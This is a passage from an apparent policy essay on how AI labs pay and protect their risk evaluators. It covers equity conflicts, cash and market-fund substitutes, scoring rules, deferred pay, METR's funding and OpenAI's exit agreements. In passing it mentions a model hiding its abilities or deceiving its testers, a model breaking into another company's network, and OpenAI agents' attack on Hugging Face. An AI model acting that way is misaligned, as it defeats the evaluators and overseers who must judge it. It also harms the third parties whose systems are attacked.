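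Banking law gives a supervisor more to check than Measure 8.3 does. Article 92 requires a bank to have its pay policy reviewed centrally and independently at least once a year, to see whether the bank followed its own procedures. A supervisor can ask for that review, read a risk officer's bonus formula and see who approved it. An official checking compliance with Measure 8.3 would first have to decide what an unbiased incentive looks like at a lab.

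California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects almost the same people. It covers employees of the most advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not retaliate against these employees for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

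An evaluator could claim retaliation if a manager refused her a bonus because she had made such a report. She would have no such claim if the report became known and the share price fell, because investors would have caused the loss, not her employer. The protection therefore helps evaluators with damage to their careers, which matters to all of them, but does not compensate them for losses on their shares.

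### Publishing how risk staff are paid

Labs could also adopt the banking standard on pay disclosure before anyone settles how to pay risk staff. The Financial Stability Board asks large financial firms to publish an annual report on pay. The report should cover how the firm decides on pay, measures performance, and chooses between cash and equity. It should also give total pay for senior executives and for employees who materially affect the firm's risks, divided into fixed and variable pay and into cash and shares.

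According to the press accounts, Anthropic's prospectus had nothing as detailed about the people who evaluate its models. A similar report from each lab would show how much equity evaluators hold only if it listed them separately. The Board's categories combine everyone who affects a firm's risks, so a lab that copied them could put its evaluators in the same total as the research leads whose models they test.

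Privacy is hard to protect in such small groups. If four people at a lab could stop a release, even their average pay might reveal what one of them earns. The lab could instead publish a percentage, such as the share of the group's total pay that came in company equity. From a figure like 5% or 80%, outsiders would learn most of what they need to know about the incentive without learning anyone's salary.

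## What could replace company equity in risk staff's pay?

A lab that wanted to publish a low figure for its evaluators' equity would have to pay them in something else. An evaluator might get $600,000 a year in stock units, which vest in four equal annual instalments. If her warning lowers the share price by 4%, one year's grant loses $24,000. After a few years, she also holds unvested units from earlier grants. At a steady share price, her unvested units total $1.5 million just after each new grant, so the same fall costs her $60,000. Each substitute for equity removes some of this loss, but has different drawbacks for her and the lab.

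### Cash

The simplest substitute is cash equal to the value of the shares on the day the lab would have granted them. The lab could pay it on the dates when the shares would have vested, so the employee would have the same reason to stay. A $600,000 grant, for example, would become $150,000 a year for four years. A fall in the share price would not reduce these payments, as long as the lab could still make them.

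A risk employee paid in cash instead of equity is still influenced by whoever decides her promotion, and she still loses her job if the lab fails. Her pay can also still follow the share price, with a year's delay, if the lab raises her cash award every year to keep up with what product engineers made on their shares. The lab could avoid this by fixing her award for several years or by basing it on a survey of pay at many companies.

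She could also undo the arrangement by using the cash to buy company shares, and Anthropic's share purchase plan would give her a discount. A lab that paid risk staff in cash would have to exclude them from such plans and forbid them to buy its shares elsewhere, including through relatives. It could hardly stop her husband from earning equity if he also worked there, so she would have to declare his holdings.

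### A market fund

Risk staff may find fixed cash less attractive than shares that could double in value. The lab could instead promise them an amount that rises and falls with a broad market fund, which owns small stakes in hundreds or thousands of companies.

Some of the link to the lab would remain, because a broad fund may own shares in the lab and in its backers. Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Suppose Anthropic makes up 1% of the fund, Alphabet and Amazon together make up 8%, and their Anthropic shares account for 4% of their own value:

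exposure to Anthropic = 1% + (8% × 4%) = 1.32%

With $600,000 in the fund, she would lose $317 if Anthropic's shares fell by 4%.

She could lose more if her finding alarmed investors about every AI company, for example because any sufficiently capable model would pose the same danger. AI shares often fall together. On the morning after Anthropic's debut, its shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened, and Nvidia, CoreWeave, AMD and Intel each fell by at least 2%, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. If such companies made up 30% of her fund and all fell by 4%, she would lose $7,200. That is less than a third of what she would lose on the shares, and she would lose even less with a fund that excluded technology companies. Google DeepMind has an extra reason to choose such a fund, since Alphabet is among the largest companies in most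 broad funds.

The lab should pick the fund, because an evaluator who chose her own could put all the money into AI companies. The lab would also have to buy shares in the fund when it promised the pay, or find more cash later if markets rose. Staff would have to accept that the fund could fall for reasons unrelated to their work. The Nasdaq lost more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

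### Selling the shares for her

To save cash, a lab could keep granting stock units but sell the shares automatically as soon as they vest. Many listed companies already sell part of each instalment this way to cover the employee's income tax. Selling all of it would stop her from building up a large holding, but she would still have up to $1.5 million in unvested units.

To remove that exposure too, the lab could promise her a sum in dollars instead of a number of shares. On each vesting date it would issue $150,000 worth of shares at that day's price and sell them immediately. If the price had halved, she would get twice as many shares and the same money. For her, this is almost the same as cash. The other shareholders would pay for it, because each new issue would slightly reduce the portion of the company they own.

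Shares can be sold automatically only if there is a market for them. Until OpenAI goes public, it would have to arrange a tender offer to sell an evaluator's shares, or buy them back itself. Anthropic would have to exempt its risk staff from the staged sale dates it agreed to for its listing, and its bankers might have to consent.

A blind trust removes a risk employee's conflict of interest only if the trustee must sell all her shares by a set date, and she could agree to such a sale without a trust. In a blind trust, the trustee decides when to sell the shares and doesn't tell her what the trust owns. This stops her from timing a sale, but she knows which shares she put in, and she has good reason to assume she still owns them until she learns that the trustee has sold them.

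### What the law allows

US insider-trading law makes it awkward for an evaluator to sell her shares, because her job is to find out important things that investors don't know. A 10b5-1 plan, which schedules sales in advance, protects her only if she adopted it in good faith before she had the information, and someone who tests unreleased models all year may have trouble finding a time when she has none. A lab could avoid this problem by making a selling plan part of her contract when she joins, before she has seen any results.

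If her tests showed that a model was much better than investors expected, she could still cheat by cancelling the plan and keeping her shares. The law is far weaker against people who decide not to sell, so the lab would have to make the plan irrevocable.

She might prefer to hedge, for example by buying an option that gains value when the share price falls. US law generally lets an ordinary employee hedge shares she already owns, though it bars directors and senior officers from short selling their own company's stock. But hedging on inside information is illegal, just as selling on it is, and she can lose the protection of a 10b5-1 plan if she hedges the shares in it. Many company policies also ban hedging.

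If a lab did allow hedging, it should arrange the hedge itself and match it to the number of shares the evaluator owns. An evaluator who hedged more shares than she owned would make money when the price fell, which would give her a reason to exaggerate a danger.

### A smaller or conditional stake

Some labs may want risk staff to keep a little equity, perhaps because they think it makes colleagues trust them more. If a lab cut an employee's yearly equity grant from $600,000 to $60,000 and paid the rest in cash, a 4% fall in the equity's value would cost her $2,400 instead of $24,000. Her conscience or professional pride could more easily outweigh the smaller loss.

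A small stake can grow into a large one. A grant valued at $60,000 at Anthropic's share price at the end of 2025 was worth about $411,000 by 3 December 2026. A limit on new grants would not have prevented this. The lab would need to limit the current value of a risk employee's whole holding and sell the excess at regular intervals. The limit should also include any grant the employee received when hired. Otherwise, the lab could keep the yearly award small and put most of the equity in the signing package.

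A more ambitious idea is equity that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial. An evaluator would then lose money from disasters that would not lower the value of ordinary shares. But the payout would depend on somebody building the technology, so she would still gain from letting development continue. It is also unclear who would decide that the condition had been met, or what she would live on in the meantime.

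### Shares pledged to charity

An evaluator who promises her shares to charity no longer profits from them when the price rises. Anthropic encourages such gifts by matching staff donations. The matching programme accounted for $2.0 billion of non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

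Employees who pledge shares to charity may also gain votes. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale to the public, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Under the filing, another class, Class E, gives employees votes but no economic rights. Employees reportedly receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they pledge to charity.

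The votes themselves don't give anyone a reason to protect the share price. But if votes do depend on pledges, an evaluator paid in cash would have nothing to pledge and would get hardly any votes. Paying risk staff in cash would then reduce their say on those matters, unless Anthropic gave them votes in some other way.

A pledge also leaves the donor with a reason to want a high share price. If she has pledged all of a $3 million holding and the delay lowers the price by 4%, her charity loses $120,000, or $240,000 if the company matches each share with another. If the charity can save a life for $5,000, she may think of the delay as 24 fewer lives saved, or 48 with the match. Someone who takes giving seriously could find that harder to accept than having to buy a smaller house.

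Much depends on when the charity sells the shares. She could give them now to a donor-advised fund, an account from which she later recommends gifts to charities. She can't take them back, and if the fund sells them at once, nothing she finds afterwards will change how much the charities get. If she has only pledged to give the shares in 2030, the amount the charity gets will depend on what they are worth then. If she is also free to change her mind, the pledge has hardly reduced her own stake.

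Pledged shares can't replace an employee's yearly income, because she can't live on shares she gives away. A pledge can only deal with wealth she doesn't need.

### What cash would cost a lab

Replacing $600,000 of yearly equity with cash for 100 people would cost $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, so:

cost as a share of revenue = $15 million ÷ $16,956 million = about 0.09%

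At that rate, Anthropic takes in $60 million in about eight hours. Its charge for matching staff donations in that quarter was 33 times as large. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million over the same three months, but it already records stock pay as an expense, so the change would affect its cash more than its reported loss. A lab with revenue of $500 million a year would find it much harder, since the same $60 million for 100 people would be 12% of its revenue.

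The $60 million covers the shares' value when the lab grants them. Staff would also want something for the growth they give up, which has recently been large at Anthropic. The company raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and its listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Excluding the $107 billion raised in the listing and private placements, its valuation rose more than 40% in six months.

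How much more they would ask for depends on what they expect from the shares. Suppose the evaluator thinks the shares will rise by 20% a year. The four instalments of $150,000 would grow to $180,000, $216,000, $259,200 and $311,040, or about $966,000 in total, so she might want 61% more cash before agreeing to swap. A cautious colleague with a mortgage might take less than $600,000, because cash is certain and the shares might collapse before she could sell them. There seems to be no study of how much cash AI staff want in place of equity.

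The table shows the yearly cost for 100 people at different premiums, compared with a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

| Extra cash on top of the grant's value | Cost per person | Cost for 100 people | Share of yearly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $600,000 | $60 million | 0.09% |
| 50% | $900,000 | $90 million | 0.13% |
| 100% | $1.2 million | $120 million | 0.18% |
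| Enough to match the share price's rise from the end of 2025 to 3 December 2026 | $4.1 million | $411 million | 0.61% |

Anthropic can afford even the last row. But if a lab promised in advance to match the shares' performance, its risk staff's pay would still depend on the share price, just as it does with equity. The premium therefore has to be a fixed amount, agreed before anyone knows how the shares will perform.

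A fixed premium would also affect who applies. The people most convinced that the lab's value will rise sharply would tend to choose jobs that still come with shares, so those who took the cash would on average be less excited about its prospects. That may be fine for a job that consists of looking for faults, but it would be a problem if the most excited people were also the best at finding them.

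### Staff who already own shares

Changing how risk staff are paid does little about the equity they already hold. An evaluator with $3 million in shares would lose $120,000 if the share price fell 4%, even with all future pay in cash. At Anthropic, early staff with cheap options are the most likely to be in this position.

Unvested units are easier to deal with, because the lab still controls them. It could convert them into cash payments on the original vesting dates. If the evaluator could choose the day that sets the conversion price, she could convert just before bad news she knew was coming. The lab could largely prevent this by using the average price over several weeks, on dates set long in advance for everyone.

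Vested shares take longer to sell. Anthropic's staged release would let her sell 45% of her $3 million holding by early 2027. If she did, she would still have $1.65 million in shares, and a 4% fall in their price would cost her $66,000. According to Mint, she would have to sell the rest through a preset plan, which she could not adjust in response to a headline.

Early employees who sell their shares can owe a lot of tax, because nearly the whole sale price is profit, and in California federal and state taxes together can take more than a third of it. US government officials who are required to sell shares because of a conflict of interest can postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds, but private employees don't have that right. A lab that made selling a condition of the job could cover the cost of paying the tax early, or give people a year or two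 to sell in stages.

While staff are selling their shares, the lab would have to decide what they may work on. A bank can reassign an analyst with a conflict of interest to cover another company. At a lab whose value depends on one family of models, almost any important evaluation affects the share price, so reassigning an evaluator would not remove the conflict. If the lab barred large shareholders from making the final judgement while they sell, it might lose its best evaluators for a year. It could instead let them run tests and have someone without shares draw the conclusions.

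The same problem is worse for transfers from product teams. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested units wants to move to the risk team. If she must convert them to cash, she gives up growth that her old colleagues keep, and she may decide not to move. But letting transfers keep their units would slowly fill the risk team with people who own a lot of equity. The lab could convert her units at an average price and pay her the same premium as everyone else on the team. It should also require transfers to stay for, say, at least two years, so that an engineer who expects the shares to fall can't move for a few months just to lock in a high price.

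Risk staff also move to product teams. An evaluator paid in cash may hope for a product job that comes with a large grant of shares, which gives her a reason to avoid antagonizing the people there. A waiting period before she could receive equity would weaken this incentive. It would also make it harder to leave the risk team, which could deter some good candidates from joining.

### Who would have to give up equity?

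An engineer builds an evaluation, an evaluator runs it, her manager edits the report and an executive decides whether to release the model. If the evaluator is the only one paid in cash instead of equity, someone with equity can still soften her conclusion.

One workable rule is to replace equity for everyone who can change a finding after the evidence is in. For each release, the lab would record who chose the tests, who set the pass mark, who wrote the conclusions and who had the right to alter them. All of these people would give up equity. An engineer who only maintained the test software would not have to, provided somebody else could repeat the test.

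Many engineers divide their time between building safeguards and judging them. Splitting their pay in the same way would leave them with a conflict of interest. An engineer who spends 30% of her week on evaluation, and gets 30% of her equity in cash, would still receive the remaining $420,000 a year in shares. To remove the conflict, either she must give up all the shares or the lab must give the judging to someone else.

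A manager who can rewrite the report belongs on the list too. This will be unpopular, because managers usually have more equity than the people who work for them. A lab could keep a manager off the list by taking away her right to alter the text. She could still attach her objections, and the executives would read both. Either way, a lab couldn't evade the rule by paying twenty junior evaluators in cash while a product director with shares wrote the summary.

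No such plan can offset the stakes that executives and founders hold. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how models work internally, had an estimated net worth of $20 billion at the offering price, according to Financial Express. Presumably almost all of it is in company shares, so a 4% fall in the share price would cost him something like $800 million, and paying his salary in cash would not change that. For people like him, the realistic aim is to ensure that nobody with a stake in the company has edited the findings they receive.

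Replacing equity for 1,000 people at $600,000 each would cost $600 million a year, a little under 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Doing so for all 5,300 staff would cost about $3.2 billion, or nearly 5%. Some critics of equity would like every technical employee to give it up, so that nobody with influence over a model gains from its release. Anthropic might be able to pay for that, but its rivals could still offer the same engineers shares. Starting with the roughly 100 people who can change a finding costs far less and covers those whose equity does the most harm.

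### Outside evaluators

A lab could also leave some of the judging to people who have never worked for it. The nonprofit METR is the best-known example.

METR relies on donations, and says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes METR's conflict policy as stating that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. METR therefore can't lose a fee from the lab by reporting honestly.

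METR does get other things from labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units by which labs measure and charge for use. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, acknowledges in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several labs also let it use their models free for its own research, even when it isn't evaluating them. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw this access, so METR's position would be rather like that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who needed the factory to hire them again.

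METR also accepts donations from individual lab employees, but it excludes senior decision-makers and caps these donations at half of its funding. The donors are probably giving money they made on their shares. Suppose they provide 40% of METR's income and give half as much when the share price halves. METR would lose 20% of its income even if no lab had paid it directly.

In September 2026 a dispute began over a less direct link of this kind. Bass (2026), a Substack author, alleged that METR depends on Anthropic's success because METR's funders own Anthropic shares, and called for a congressional investigation. The allegation remains unverified, and Protos reported it without assessing whether it was true.

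Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a Forbes report that Protos cites. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at the May valuation. Bass alleges that the stake makes up most of the portfolio of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and that Good Ventures is the main funder of METR and of many other organisations that warn about AI. The foundation's latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it groups private investments into general categories and does not name Anthropic, so it does not show how much of the portfolio the stake makes up.

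Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that works with Good Ventures. He wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter answered that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Bass goes too far when he writes that the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll, because METR's policy contradicts this claim. But the replies from Moskovitz and Berger don't fully answer his complaint. A foundation can want a high share price to fund its grants, just as an evaluator can want one after pledging her shares to charity.

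The size of the conflict depends on how much of METR's money comes from these funders, and Protos gives no figure for that. Suppose it is half, that Anthropic shares make up 60% of the funders' assets, and that they cut their grants in proportion to any loss. If a harsh report took 4% off the share price:

loss of funding = 4% × 60% × 50% = 1.2%

METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months, so 1.2% would be about $850,000. That is a significant sum for a nonprofit, but it wouldn't come out of any evaluator's own savings, and large foundations often even out their grants over several years. An employee with $3 million in shares has a much more direct reason to hold back.

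Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more persuasive case against METR that doesn't depend on tracing anyone's shares. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people that close to a client. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The September agreement that gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and internal transcripts runs for only eight weeks.

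By late October, however, METR had publicly questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This is only mild evidence of independence, since an evaluator can publish one criticism and still hold back a worse one.

Paying outside evaluators properly would reduce their reliance on donors with AI shares. Barnes writes that fundraising partly limits METR's recruiting, especially because AI companies' pay has risen so fast. Labs could pay into a common fund that chose the evaluators and paid them regardless of what they found, as the central fund in Gujarat did. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 0.1% contribution from that company alone would raise about $68 million a year. The labs would also have to guarantee access to their models for several years, because even a well-funded evaluator can't test a model that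 the lab won't let it use.

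## What should risk staff be rewarded for, and who should decide?

A lab that takes away an evaluator's shares still controls her bonus, her promotion and whether she keeps her job. Concern about any of these could make her hesitate to raise a warning. The lab therefore has to decide what to reward her for and who judges whether she has done it. This is hard because the best result of good risk work is often that no incident occurs.

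### Counting tests, findings and quiet years

Finishing the assessments planned for the year makes more sense as a basic requirement of the job than as a way to earn extra money. It is the easiest thing to reward, since anyone can check whether a report exists, and a missing report is a real failure. But an evaluator can finish on time by making each assessment shallower or by arguing for a short plan. Plans also go out of date. If testing in March shows that a new model is unexpectedly good at deceiving its testers, the evaluator ought to drop something else and investigate, and a bonus for finishing January's plan would penalise her for doing so.

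A bonus for flaws that somebody else confirms comes closer to what the lab wants, but it encourages trivial findings. At $2,000 per confirmed flaw, an evaluator who writes up twenty rewordings of one harmful request earns $40,000, while a colleague who spends the same month establishing that the model hides its abilities during tests earns $2,000. The lab could pay more for serious flaws, but then evaluators would gain by exaggerating them. Two friends could also confirm each other's findings. And someone who tests a model thoroughly and correctly concludes that it is sound would earn nothing.

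A fairer version pays her when an independent repeat of her test agrees with her result, whether or not she found a problem. This is close to the accuracy bonus for the Gujarat pollution auditors. It removes the reward for reporting more problems, but it only works for tests that somebody can repeat, and the second tester must not know the first result.

Paying for the absence of incidents is the worst of these ideas, although it sounds the closest to the lab's goal. Suppose an evaluator gets a $50,000 bonus for each year without a serious incident, and in November she finds signs that a model broke into another company's network in August. Reporting them would lose her the bonus, so she has a reason to decide that the logs are ambiguous. The bonus also does little to encourage careful work. If her best efforts cut the yearly chance of an incident from 10% to 5%, they add only $2,500 to her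 expected bonus, and a careless evaluator would still collect the full amount nine years out of ten. An evaluator would also lose the bonus if executives overruled her warning and an incident followed.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A lab can reward evaluators for accurate forecasts as well as for the number of flaws they find. Before a release, the evaluator states the chance of a specific event, such as an outside team getting past the model's safeguards within a month. The lab later compares her estimate with what happened.

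If a forecaster's penalty is the distance between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, she does best to report 0% for every event she thinks unlikely. Suppose she believes the chance is 20%. If she says so, her penalty is 0.8 one time in five and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.32. If she says 0%, the average is 0.20.

Under a proper scoring rule, people expect the best score when they state the probability they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It squares the distance:

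penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

For an evaluator who believes the chance is 20%, the expected penalties are:

saying 20%: 0.2 × (0.20 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.20 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

saying 5%: 0.2 × (0.05 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0)² = 0.1805 + 0.002 = 0.1825

The table shows what she can expect from several forecasts under each formula.

| What she says when she believes 20% | Expected penalty, simple distance | Expected penalty, Brier score |
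| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Honesty is best whatever she believes, because the expected Brier penalty always comes to:

belief × (1 − belief) + (forecast − belief)²

She can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when her forecast equals her belief.

The reward for honesty is small, though. If the lab deducts $50,000 times each penalty from her bonus, reporting 5% when her real estimate is 20% costs her $1,125 on average. That would hardly matter if she expected reporting 20% to cost her $120,000 on her shares, so scoring can't make up for leaving the equity in place.

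Scores are also comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. An honest forecaster expects a penalty of about 0.01 on events with a 1% chance and about 0.16 on events with a 20% chance, so anyone free to choose her questions would pick the easy ones.

A useful warning can worsen the evaluator's score. If she forecasts a 20% chance of an incident and the lab then fixes the flaw, the incident doesn't happen and she gets a penalty of 0.04. The lab could instead ask for the chance of an incident if it releases the model unchanged, and cancel the score if it changes the model. But if a cancelled forecast counted as a penalty of zero, she could avoid bad scores by always giving alarming forecasts.

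Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to reward properly. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. When nothing happens, an evaluator who honestly says 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who says 0.1% gets 0.000001. There is an 82% chance that twenty releases will pass without a disaster, which would leave the complacent evaluator with the better record. The honest evaluator still does better on average, but at $50,000 a point the advantage is worth about $4 a forecast. The lab would need about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing even one disaster. Other proper scoring rules penalise overconfidence about rare events more heavily, but the lab would still see too few disasters to judge the forecasts well.

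Labs could score evaluators' forecasts of things that happen often, such as whether a second team will reproduce a result or whether outsiders will break a safeguard within thirty days. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust an evaluator's judgement about catastrophes, though it's unclear how far the skill carries over.

A largely fixed salary seems best for most risk staff, with a small bonus based mainly on the results of independent repeats of their tests. Forecast scores could also count a little toward the bonus. Whoever decides on promotions should see the same evidence, since a promotion may well be worth more to an evaluator than any bonus.

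### Deferred cash and withheld risks

Some failures come to light only years later, so a lab could defer part of an evaluator's pay and cancel it if she turns out to have hidden something. Banks call this malus. Clawback, which means recovering pay she has already received, is harder because she may have spent the money. Deferred pay for risk staff should be in cash, not shares.

If any incident were enough to cancel her deferred pay, she would have a reason to hide incidents, as she would with a bonus for quiet years. It is better to cancel the pay only if she knew of a serious risk and kept it from the people deciding on the release. She should keep the money if she made an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

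How well malus (cancelling deferred pay) deters staff from hiding risks depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose reporting a risk would cost an evaluator $50,000 in lost promotion, and she would forfeit $150,000 in deferred cash if caught hiding it. On those two sums alone, she is better off reporting only if the chance that someone later proves what she knew is greater than one in three. The lab should therefore keep every test result and draft report where she can't delete them. Even then, malus can't penalise someone who avoids finding out about a risk. An evaluator who stops testing after 20 attempts has withheld nothing, so only a second team repeating the tests would reveal what she missed.

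An experiment with bank loan officers gives some idea of how deferring pay affects careful work. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited about 200 officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience. The officers judged real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid on schedule. Each session had six applications: four from borrowers who had done so, one from a borrower who had defaulted, and one that the lender had turned down.

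In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees for each extra section of a file they wanted to read. The money came out of a 108-rupee allowance, and they could keep whatever they didn't spend. The number of sections they bought therefore shows how much they were willing to give up to check an application properly.

Under the basic pay scheme, a loan officer earned 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for declining any application and nothing for approving a bad loan. A stronger scheme also deducted money for approving bad loans. A volume bonus scheme paid officers for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad.

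The stronger scheme made officers more careful. When officers had to pay to read sections of an application, they read 0.8 to 1.2 more sections per application, compared with an average of about four. They were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had defaulted. Officers on the volume bonus approved about 8 percentage points more applications than those on the basic scheme and rated the same applicants as safer, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. Cole and colleagues could not tell whether these officers had examined the applications less carefully, wanted to protect their reputations or had convinced themselves that the applicants were safer. This result is worrying for AI labs because executives may see an evaluator's rating without the evidence behind it.

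When the researchers delayed the officers' pay by three months, measured effort fell by 5% to 14%. In one estimate the fall was much steeper under the stronger scheme, where officers paid immediately bought 1.2 more sections than those on the basic scheme, and officers who had to wait bought about 0.5 fewer. Deferral also appeared to weaken the harmful incentive, since officers approved more profitable loans under a delayed volume bonus than under an immediate one.

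The experiment captures the drawback of deferring pay but not the main benefit a lab would want from it, which is time for evidence to emerge. The researchers already knew which loans had gone bad, so the delay revealed nothing new. The experiment also didn't take money from anyone for concealing a risk. Cole and colleagues tested something like a clawback by giving officers 200 rupees at the start that they could lose through bad approvals. This seemed to increase effort, but not by a statistically significant amount.

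The results suggest that a lab should pay evaluators promptly for careful testing and defer only a separate sum, which an evaluator forfeits if she conceals a risk. They also suggest choosing evaluators well. Officers at the 75th percentile of effort viewed about 45% more sections than those at the 25th, while the stronger pay scheme increased the number viewed by only 20% to 30% when sections cost money and about 8% when they were free.

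### Who sets the pay, and who can dismiss

All these measures leave room for judgement, and a product director who makes the judgement can punish a warning without saying so. The remuneration committee should decide the head of risk's pay, as banking rules already require in some places. Commercial managers shouldn't have a vote, but if they know that the risk team's reports arrive late or miss the point, they can tell the committee in writing.

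The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026) advises that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's pay, performance review, budget and dismissal. If the bank removes her, it should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. She should also be able to meet the board without executive directors. AI labs have no equivalent supervisor, but they could adopt the other measures. Public disclosure would make it difficult to dismiss a troublesome risk officer quietly.

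Even without managers, the committee can have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's outside directors, for example, receive most of their pay in stock. Anthropic could let the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, veto the dismissal of its Responsible Scaling Officer.

A board committee can hardly assess a hundred evaluators one by one. It could set the rules and the total pay budget, leave individual decisions to the head of risk, and check once a year how staff who raised serious objections have fared in pay and promotions compared with their colleagues. The comparison would be rough with so few people, but the committee would probably notice if every objector's career had stalled.

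The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also mentions that some banks let their risk officer veto a loan but not approve one, because an officer who had approved a loan would find it awkward to criticise it later. An evaluator who has personally approved a model's release has the same difficulty when users report problems.

Executives can also weaken a risk team by cutting its budget, without changing anyone's pay. In 2023 OpenAI said it would commit 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI disbanded the team about a year later, days after both team leaders announced they were leaving. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

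To protect the risk staff's budget, the board would have to fix it two or three years ahead and keep the sole power to reduce it. The amount should depend on how much testing the lab's models need. If the budget were a share of revenue, it would shrink whenever a warning hurt sales.

Requiring board consent to dismiss the head of risk does not protect most of the people whose findings matter. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

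There have been similar disputes before. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* says OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner after he sent the board a memo about the company's poor cybersecurity. It gives only his side, though it notes that the company cited a leak.

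Outsiders can't tell whether these were the real reasons, and many colleagues probably can't either. The three employees fired in October warned that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on remaining staff. A lab could reduce this uncertainty by having an outside reviewer, chosen by the board committee, examine the dismissal of anyone who had raised a serious risk in the past year. The employee would stay on full pay until the review ended. If the lab suspected a leak, it could suspend her access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

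### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use pay that people have already earned to pressure them when they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Even acknowledging the agreement would breach it, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity.

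Some leavers had only seven days to sign, according to Business Insider. OpenAI told one person who refused that it could stop him from selling his equity. Being unable to sell shares in a private company comes close to losing them. Signing did not end the threat to leavers' equity. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that leavers would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company.

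Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He risked it to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, though he still couldn't reveal its secrets because of confidentiality obligations from when he joined.

After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents he had signed in April 2023, which cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. That week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles, and released people from existing bans unless both sides had promised not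 to criticise each other.

If Altman's first claim is true, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but the threat may still have kept people quiet. Some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain have a similar worry. Their contracts forbid them to criticise the company for life, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who leave. Google has since dropped the lifelong ban for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. British law voids any term that prevents a protected whistleblowing disclosure. One employee said that if the ban is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

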